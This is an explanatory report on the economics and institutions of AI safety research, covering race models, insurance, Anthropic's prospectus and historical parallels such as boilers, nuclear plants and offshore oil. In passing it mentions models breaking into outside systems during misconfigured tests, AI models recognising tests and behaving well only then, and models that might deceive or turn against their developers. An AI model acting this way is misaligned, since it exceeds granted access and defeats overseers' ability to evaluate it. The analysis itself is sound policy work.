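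Survey respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. They rated damage to their careers at about 1, but it seriously concerned some of them. One doctoral student, whose supervisor was interested only in benchmarks, was disguising social research as ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

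There are also good reasons for caution. Interviewees complained about badly designed trials, and developers may replace a model before a study of it is finished. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly at a conference on safe and ethical AI, and people who already cared about human studies were probably more willing to be interviewed. Funders could lower everyone's costs by paying for shared participant panels and for ethics review, which many nonprofits and companies lack.

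### Safety and ethics researchers

Many people who know how to study AI's effects on users work in AI ethics, which focuses on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Some ethics researchers object that safety research diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers find ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a model.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. The 6,442 safety and ethics papers mentioned earlier came from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and had 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

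The researchers found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Only 17 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent, so the separation is real but not enormous.

There is only weak evidence that contact between the two groups depends on a few people. Roytburg and Miller inferred this because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the groups. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53 percent, because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in any such network. Half of the 4,564 authors fell into neither group, since their papers used terms from both. The study covers only conference papers, and people can read and use each other's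 work without writing together.

The divide matters most where one group needs skills that the other has. A safety team that wants to know whether a chatbot can manipulate people could save a year by working with someone who has run such experiments before. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the other respondents did. Grants for joint projects would help if both groups had a say in choosing the question. If a technical team merely adds a small user study at the end, the grant will make the evidence look stronger without improving it.

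### Health physics

AI safety has fellowships and conferences but no licence, agreed qualification or professional body that most people in the field belong to. Radiation protection acquired these within about 20 years. In 1942 the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory was preparing to run the first nuclear reactor and hired physicists to protect the staff. These physicists, who became known as health physicists, built instruments, measured workers' radiation doses and set exposure limits. Some went on to do the same at the project's much larger plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

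After the war the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, paid for graduate training in health physics. Practitioners founded the Health Physics Society in the mid-1950s, and a journal and a certification board soon followed. A hospital or power company could then hire a health physicist without working out for itself what one should know. Practitioners could also change employers without leaving the profession, and they had colleagues elsewhere who could judge their work.

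These advantages would be useful in AI, where each employer devises its own tests of applicants. But health physicists could measure a dose, and they knew roughly how much was dangerous from decades of injuries caused by X-rays and radium. AI safety researchers have no comparable unit and disagree about which tests mean anything. An exam written today might mostly certify that people know methods that fail on the next model. A professional society could more easily begin with a code of conduct and help for members who get into trouble for reporting a danger.

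Having their own profession did much less to help health physicists restrain an employer that wanted to go ahead. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. The plant had radiation specialists and limits on such releases, but it released the iodine anyway. People living downwind didn't find out until 1986.

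Karl Morgan, who ran health physics at Oak Ridge for almost three decades and was the society's first president, also clashed with his employer. In 1971 he planned to criticise a proposed type of reactor at a conference in Germany. By his own account, laboratory managers had copies of his paper destroyed and replaced it with a version without the criticism. He retired from Oak Ridge the next year and later testified against nuclear companies in court. If the profession's most prominent member could not publish a warning while he worked for the laboratory, a junior researcher at an AI company has little reason to expect a professional society to protect her.

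Still, health physicists inside the Manhattan Project could see doses and equipment that secrecy hid from everyone else. Safety staff would lose similar access if they were moved out of AI companies. The law later gave some health physicists both access and authority. American hospitals that use radioactive material for treatment must appoint a radiation safety officer with the power to stop unsafe work. An AI company could voluntarily give a safety researcher the same power, but could also withdraw it just before a release.

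## What a competing company gains and loses from safety research

A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected harm is $100 million. A $10 million safety project would prevent the accident. But the company would bear only 5 percent of the damage, through lost sales, repairs and compensation, and other people would bear the rest. The project is worth $5 million to the company, so going ahead would leave it $5 million worse off, while society as a whole would be $90 million better off.

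To pay for itself, the project has to bring the company another $5 million. Some of that may come from customers, since a business will pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete its files. Customers have less reason to pay for the protection of strangers. A drug company gains nothing extra from a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon, and it may resent refusals that interrupt its legitimate work.

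A good reputation is also worth money. Anthropic has warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But AI developers partly share a reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company that prevents an accident therefore also protects its rivals, without their paying for it, and their accidents can still harm it.

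Safety work can also attract staff. If ten researchers each accept $100,000 a year less to work for a company they trust, the company saves $1 million a year. The benefit of avoiding regulation is harder to estimate. Lawmakers tend to react to the worst accident in an industry, so one company's caution does little to prevent a strict law. A company that already meets the likely standard may even welcome the law, because its rivals would then have to pay for the same precautions.

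Customers, recruits and lawmakers can reward a company only for what they can see. They can easily see that it has announced a safety research programme, but not whether the research works.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

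A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose e and µ both equal 1, and neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose the same safety level, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance to about 51 percent. At a safety level of 0.8, that extra chance is worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But the team also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. So both teams keep cutting their safety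 levels until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they had agreed on complete safety, each would have had the same chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With n teams, the safety level is µ/(en), or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

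Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader worries that the runner-up could drop all its precautions to catch up. At e = 1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, or the runner-up could overtake it. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead averages one-third, so the winner's average safety level is also one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

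The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the paper's equations.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With less enmity between teams, open information can be safer than private information, though ignorance is still safest. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when skill matters far more than cutting corners. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

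These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything, which has not been true of the AI market so far. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company that comes second this year can still make money and try again. But short leads leave a cautious developer little time before a rival overtakes it.

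Another assumption of the race model is that safety work always slows a team down. In Gan's model of compute, a developer that took its extra safety compute from customers did not slow down. The teams in the race also have no customers who might pay for safety. On the other hand, each team suffers as much from its own disaster as anyone else does, unlike the company that bore only 5 percent of the harm. So competition can make a company cut safety even if it would bear the full harm of an accident.

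The race model covers precautions, but it also suggests how research could reduce the risk. Suppose researchers find a method that gives the same protection for half the loss of speed, and every team can use it. In the model's equations, this has the same effect as doubling µ. For the two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. This gives funders a good reason to pay for research that makes precautions slow teams down less and to publish the results, and developers a good reason to share such methods even with rivals. Publishing measurements of capability, however, could raise the chance of disaster if the companies are hostile to one another.

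### Safety that customers will buy

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a market in which safety saves companies money. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency loses money or goodwill with each mistake. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

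In the model, the agencies invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take bookings from its rivals. It gains from those bookings, but the industry as a whole doesn't earn more from them. If two agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), then by Tsoy's formulas a small cut in one agency's costs is worth about 1.7 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

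The agencies may still invest less in safety than would be best for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Competition among more agencies also usually lowers each one's profit, so each has less to gain from safety training.

The provider tends to invest too little in safety training. The training helps every agency, but the provider has to recover its cost through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. If it captures half the benefit, it may do much less than half the amount of training that would be best for the industry. With one plausible set of numbers in Tsoy's formulas, it does a quarter of that amount. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, which doesn't cover the benefit to the others.

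Extra training by the provider doesn't always make the final product safer. Each agency aims for a certain level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, so it does less when the provider does more. The product becomes safer only once the provider's own work exceeds that level.

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety in the agencies' chatbots or audit the provider's AI model. In Tsoy's model, neither measure reduces total safety, and a high enough minimum raises it. But a minimum that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to stop using AI. Fines for accidents also increase safety investment, but they reduce profits. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. Dividing the same liability differently between the provider and the agencies changes only the fees.

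Other recent models lead to different results. Tsoy explains that in a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak safety rules could backfire and lower investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler assumptions about costs and its lack of competition between firms. In another 2025 model, by Jagadeesan and colleagues, a provider can enter the market only if its AI model is safe enough compared with others. Safety therefore helps a newcomer compete, whereas in the race model it only slows a team down.

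Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly, which is optimistic because AI models can often detect tests. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Competition can help reduce those errors, but it gives companies much less reason to study whether a future model would deceive its makers, because businesses don't lose customers over that risk today.

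### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes these pressures in unusual detail. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects, but its prospectus still has to persuade investors to buy shares.

A finance professor points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that prospectuses routinely contain long lists of risks. Companies have good reason to list every danger, because investors may sue over one they weren't told about. Anthropic's warnings are therefore evidence that a pressure exists, but weak evidence of how strong it is. The company's figures and past decisions are better evidence of its strength.

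Anthropic warns that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Safak. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late release could be expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives revenue for that quarter as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay cost the company a tenth of one month's sales, it would lose $560 million. That is slightly more than the $540 million calculated earlier as a generous upper limit on its safety compute spending over half a year. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for resources, but a company may still find it much easier to pay for the research than to delay a release until the results are in.

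The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft. This is evidence that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes wait. But Anthropic would lose its own trade secrets in a theft, so it stood to gain much of the benefit. The decision is therefore a poor guide to how long it would wait to prevent harm that fell mainly on others.

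Enforcing its own rules costs Anthropic money too. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Many of the violations may have been harmless to the public, but with this much revenue involved, better policing could be expensive.

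About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. They can quickly cut their spending if a model proves unreliable, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to fix faults that customers notice. They can also leave quickly when a rival releases a better model.

It is unclear whether customers punish dangerous behaviour. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into outside computer systems during misconfigured security tests. Its revenue still grew by 45 percent in the July–September quarter, but that was down from 145 percent growth in the previous quarter, so the incidents may have put off some customers. thezvi mostly blames the slowdown on unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI, and one quarter of data isn't enough to separate these causes.

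According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down capability work unless the rest of the industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. A commercial company could hold both positions and still sincerely want everyone to slow down. Similarly, in the race model, a team that becomes more careful when others don't mostly increases its chance of losing to a less careful team.

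### Offshore oil before Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies faced a similar choice between spending on growth and spending on protection. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Eight weeks later, Edward Markey, chairman of the House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, held a hearing with the heads of five major oil companies, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010). He said the companies had spent $39 billion exploring for oil and gas over three years, and an average of $20 million a year on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response.

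Markey didn't make clear whether the $20 million was for each company or for all five together. Good Morning America took it as the average per company. That would mean the five spent about $300 million on such research over the three years, or $1 for every $130 they spent on exploration. If he meant all five together, they would have spent $1 for every $650.

Even the first ratio is less reliable than it looks. In *Responses to Written Questions*, Odum (2010), Shell's American president, told the subcommittee that Shell spent $10.6 billion on exploration over the period but had no separate research budget for safety, so any figure for its safety research must be an estimate or incomplete. The exploration figure also includes the cost of drilling wells, which makes it a poor measure of research spending. Shell's total research budget was $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion a year, and $20 million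 would have been a little under 2 percent of that.

In 2000 and 2001, Shell helped pay for an experiment that released oil and gas in deep water off Norway to learn where a blowout would spread. Markey's claim at the same hearing that the industry had invested "zero time and money" in safety and response was therefore false, and it was also inconsistent with his own figures.

The companies' emergency plans reflected worse on them than their budgets did. The same consultancy had written all five, and Markey said 90 percent of the content was identical. Four plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. BP claimed in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, but it failed to contain a much smaller one. All five companies also relied on the same equipment contractor and the same stock of chemicals for breaking up oil. Sharing equipment saves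 money, but here it left all five companies with the same weaknesses.

Joe Barton, a Republican who defended the companies at the hearing, argued they had an enormous interest in preventing another accident. He also said everyone had come to trust the blowout preventer, a device meant to seal a well in an emergency. The rig was 40 days behind schedule, and he said nobody aboard had the job of making sure each decision was safe.

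BP eventually paid tens of billions of dollars for the disaster, so it bore far more than a token share of the harm. Managers had underestimated the chance of an accident, which was part of the problem. Suppose the company in the opening example would bear half of the $100 million in expected harm but believes an accident is only a tenth as likely as it really is. It will expect the safety project to save it $5 million, the same as if it judged the danger correctly but bore only 5 percent of the harm. Research that shows managers how likely an accident is can therefore be worth more than they expect.

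Soon after the spill, BP pledged $500 million for independent research, according to the Office of Senator Markey. That was 25 times the average yearly figure from the hearing. Halliburton, a contractor on the well, denied responsibility and refused to contribute.

AI customers notice many failures and can reward a company that prevents them, unlike drivers, who couldn't tell whether their petrol came from a carefully drilled well. But for rare disasters that mostly harm other people, AI companies' incentives are much closer to those of the oil companies. Officials can check for some of the same warning signs, such as an emergency plan nobody has tried to carry out or a company that can't state its safety budget. It would be especially worrying if a developer shortened its safety tests whenever a release was running late.

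## Liability, insurance and inspection by peers

Three arrangements can hold an unsafe company accountable for the risk it creates. Courts can make it compensate the people it harms, insurers can charge it more, and other companies in the industry, which would also suffer from its accidents, can inspect it.

Liability works only if the company can pay. If courts made the company in the earlier example pay for all of a $10 billion accident, preventing it would save the company $100 million in expected damages, not $5 million. But a company with only $500 million would go bankrupt after paying a twentieth of the bill, so the accident would still cost it no more than before. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

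An insurer can pay victims when the company that harmed them can't. But a company that no longer pays for its own accidents may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways to counter this. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse cover to those who ignore safety rules, or fund safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the extra carelessness, so insurers have to tell safe customers from dangerous ones.

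Inspection by peers requires inspectors who understand the work, companies that would all be harmed by one company's accident, and a penalty that even the worst company takes seriously, but it doesn't require anyone to put a price on the risk.

### Steam boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Engineers had several wrong explanations. Some thought water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a hot boiler and the hydrogen exploded.

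In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, set up a committee to find the cause of boiler explosions. The committee couldn't afford experiments, so it planned to send out questionnaires. That summer Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham, who was investigating the explosions for Congress, read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. The proposed experiments cost about $1,500. It was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

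The researchers heated small boilers fitted with gauges, one of them made of glass, and blew up others in a quarry. They found no sign that water turned into explosive gas, and they showed that slowly rising pressure could be as deadly as a sudden surge. They also tested the metal alloy that French law required on steamboats, which was meant to melt and give warning when a boiler got too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze out part of the alloy and make it unreliable, so French owners could have obeyed the law and still had a safeguard that failed. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the work, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube.

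The institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties in its reports of 1836 and 1837. The House of Representatives refused to act until April 1838, when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people.

The resulting law was weak. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that boat owners paid inspectors $5 per inspection, and that inspectors had no instructions on what to check. The law strengthened liability by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because most owners had too little money to be worth suing.

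A second law in 1852 made the government pay the inspectors. Every year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. Inspectors could also license engineers. Western boat owners, who wanted the government to pay for inspections, were among those who pushed for these changes.

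Langlois and colleagues estimated the number of explosions per person-mile on the western rivers, counting both passengers and crew. The table averages their yearly rates. It omits 1830 because the mileage for that year repeats the figures for 1828, which looks like a copying error.

| Years | Stage | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | Before the experiments | 44 |
| 1831–38 | Experiments and reports | 20 |
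| 1839–52 | First law in force | 9 |
| 1853–60 | Second law in force | 2 |

The explosion rate had more than halved before the institute published its report. Langlois and colleagues credit much of this decline to craftsmen's many small improvements to the machinery. The 1838 law had no detectable effect beyond this trend. The 1852 law probably reduced explosions further, since the rate over the next eight years was little more than a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The rate was 77 percent below the prediction in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860, so some of the improvement might have come later without the law.

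Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but they don't test this statistically. The institute printed only 500 copies of its report, apart from the version in its journal, and few people who worked on the rivers knew about it. More of them may have learned of the findings in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from it. Around then, many boats were also installing a pump that kept water in the boilers while they were docked, which makes the effect of the research even harder to isolate. The research's clearest contribution was to rule out wrong explanations, so that lawmakers and engineers could concentrate on real weaknesses.

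The steamboat laws didn't cover factory boilers. An association in Manchester, England, began inspecting boilers in 1855, and a British company added insurance to inspection in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. The company, now called HSB, says its founders cared more about preventing explosions than about insurance. Owners would accept inspection to get cover, and the insurer would inspect properly because it had to pay for explosions it failed to prevent.

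In the early days of steam boiler insurance, the owner of a factory with two boilers could buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. By about 1916, insurers were spending roughly half of all premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. Inspectors found almost 179,000 defects in 1915, about 22,000 of them dangerous. Fitch reported that careful inspection reduced insurers' losses and warned that spending less on it could increase them. He was writing for other insurance specialists, and careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. But inspectors found so many dangerous defects that they almost certainly prevented some explosions.

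Insurers had much less influence over owners who didn't buy insurance. Hartford recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the country in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Railways didn't insure most of their locomotive boilers. Fitch noted that explosions on locomotives seemed to decline once federal regulators began to control how railways built and inspected them.

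Massachusetts appointed a board to write boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, according to *Engineering History*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published its first national code in 1915, 78 years after the Franklin Institute's second report. *Invention & Technology* credits the work to volunteers from manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies. The code gave these groups a shared standard, and state inspectors could enforce it even on owners who had no insurance.

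### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

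INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, including some inspectors lent by other companies. They look for excellence in how people run the plant, not just for compliance with the law. INPO then grades the plant but keeps its report confidential. Most of INPO's directors are chief executives of member companies, according to its description in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to explain the problems to other executives whose businesses the plant puts at risk.

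If he does nothing, INPO can take the matter to his company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, this pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership, and a plant's rating affects its insurance premiums. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explained that the companies accepted this because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them, however well run. Devanney, a blogger, adds a financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on paying for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners have to contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. He also argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

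The industry's reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported.

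But running time measures output rather than safety, and INPO wasn't the only possible cause. A plant that runs 90 percent of the time sells 50 percent more electricity than one that runs 60 percent of the time, so plant owners had a strong reason to fix faults that stopped their reactors, whether or not INPO asked them to.

INPO also worked alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies and was not meant to replace the NRC. Companies are probably more likely to act on private criticism when a public body can close their plants.

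The main objection to INPO is its secrecy. Operators may be more candid when their faults won't appear in a newspaper, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone fixes them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, obtained 56 confidential INPO reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's public reports on the same plants, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The group claimed that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the problems INPO found. The NRC disagreed and said that INPO's inspections covered more than its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The newspaper could not confirm that the leaked reports were genuine.

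If the NRC was right, many of the missing problems may not have broken any rule, but people living near a plant could not check. INPO could tell them more without publishing every report, for example by disclosing how many serious faults its inspectors found and how many remained unfixed a year later.

### One insurer for several AI developers

Trout argues that AI developers do too little safety research because they must pay large fixed costs up front and much of the benefit goes to others. The race for customers also draws research money towards other work. These incentives especially discourage exploratory research, such as looking for a new way to detect deception, because the developer may spend years on it and find nothing.

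An insurer could profit from funding safety research that no single developer would profit from funding. Suppose a $60 million project would reduce the expected accident losses of each of five developers by $20 million. A developer that paid for the project alone would lose $40 million. An insurer that covered all five developers and paid for the project would save $100 million in expected claims, for a net gain of $40 million. But if each developer had a different insurer, an insurer that paid for the project alone would also lose $40 million.

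This helps explain why Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear by itself, so lawmakers would have to require developers to buy the cover. They would also have to stop a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

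Nuclear power has a mutual insurer of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place names it among the organisations that helped the industry improve, though he gives most of the credit to the plants' own staff.

A mutual would have its own conflict of interest, because the developers would own it. They might prefer cheap cover and easy inspections to an insurer that delayed their releases. Competition between ordinary insurers has drawbacks too. Critics whom Trout cites have found insurers that undercharged to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information.

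Any AI insurer would also need a way to judge its customers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), nobody outside the industry has an independent way to tell excellent safety practice from mediocre. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is one attempt to provide one. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic did well partly because it was relatively open about its work. Openness helps outsiders, but an insurer needs to know whether a company's precautions prevent accidents.

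A regulator could judge an AI insurer partly by how it sets and spends its premiums. An insurer that spends almost nothing on inspection or research, or charges careful and careless developers the same, is probably not making anyone safer.

### Shared research and rival inspectors

Developers can also share the cost of research. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research. The four companies and several philanthropists contributed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. This deals with spillovers because the companies that will benefit from the results each pay part of the cost.

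The fund was tiny, though. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 averaged more than $10 million every six hours. The outside organisation that ran the fund announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over. The fund has awarded two rounds of grants, and the Forum plans to spend "the remaining funds" on narrow, urgent projects. That wording suggests that the money is running out and nobody has promised more, though the Forum has not announced that the fund is closing.

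Voluntary contributions are hard to sustain because each company does best if the others pay. The Forum could ask its members for a fixed percentage of their research spending every year. Several companies can also agree more easily on narrow projects than on exploratory research, where the shortage will probably be worst if Trout's argument is right.

Inspection by peers would be more ambitious. Engineers from one frontier developer would probably notice weaknesses in another's safety tests that a general auditor would miss. The Frontier Model Forum already gives developers a way to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and published an update on this work in February 2026. But developers would find it much harder to let a rival's staff inspect an unreleased model than to warn that rival about an attack.

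The nuclear companies risked less by letting peers inspect them than AI companies would. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an inspector from another company couldn't use what he learned to take their customers. An engineer inspecting a rival AI company could learn a training method worth billions of dollars. She might also give the rival a bad grade to delay its next release, or a good grade in the hope of getting one in return.

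Developers could reduce these risks by lending inspectors to an independent body for several years and keeping them away from capability research for some time afterwards. Better technology for verifying claims about AI would also help, and IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed prizes for it, funded by philanthropists. Such technology might let an inspector confirm how a company had used its computers without seeing the details of its training. But verification alone wouldn't give anyone a reason to act on a bad result, as chief executives, boards and insurance premiums did in INPO's case.

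It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI company would harm the others. Anthropic has told investors that another developer's accident could hurt it, but a company might expect to gain customers when a rival gets into trouble. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment are in the United States, China and France. A club of American developers could do little to a foreign company that refused to join, even if an accident at that company would harm them all.

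### Losses too large to insure

Boiler insurers could learn from many accidents. The United States had about 100,000 boilers in 1890, and more than 2,000 had exploded over roughly the previous decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Steamboat engines also had a standard design by the end of the 1830s, so inspectors could learn something about other boats from a fault on one. By contrast, AI developers replace their models within months, and nobody has records of past AI catastrophes to use in calculating premiums.

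Boiler inspectors could also test a boiler at one and a half times its normal pressure, and if it held, it would probably hold at normal pressure the next day. But an AI model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, so an insurer could collect many results and still misjudge the risk.

Even the boiler insurers couldn't price the worst accidents. Fitch compared predicting their timing and cost to predicting earthquakes. He thought the wisest course was to provide the best possible inspection. Inspection was enough for an insurer that could still afford its worst losses. The Brockton explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property, and by 1916 a single policy could cover several hundred thousand dollars.

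An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than any insurer could pay for. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. A fair premium would be $10 billion a year. But an insurer with $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. The insurer would be judgment-proof too, with only 1 percent of the incentive it needs to prevent the accident.

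The government could promise to pay the rest, as it often does after other disasters, but developers might then take even less care. If an accident killed most people or permanently took control away from them, no court or insurer would be able to compensate anyone. Insurance might still reduce that danger if the same precautions prevented both smaller accidents and the worst ones, as better security against hackers might. Research on whether a much more powerful model would turn against its developers might never prevent an ordinary claim, so an insurer would have little financial reason to fund it unless the law or the insurance policy required this.

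## Safety teams inside AI companies

Lawmakers, insurers and donors can push a developer to study its models, but the developer's own employees do much of the work. Whether these employees can act on a bad result depends on their position in the company, who they report to, how they get compute and whether they can stop a release.

Researchers in a separate safety team can spend two years on a problem that no current product has, under a manager who understands the work. But the people training the next model may not tell them about a change until it is finished, and an executive can cut safety work by closing one team. Safety staff who sit in every team hear about changes early, when faults are easier to fix. Their managers have launch dates to meet, though, so the safety staff tend to do whatever the product needs that month. A large developer can use both arrangements if it can find enough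 people.

A guaranteed compute budget lets researchers plan long experiments on large models, but it can leave chips idle one month and fall short the next. If the safety team has to negotiate for compute, the company can assign chips to whichever experiment looks best, but the team must compete with product managers who can promise revenue. A guaranteed minimum, with the right to ask for more, limits the drawbacks of both arrangements.

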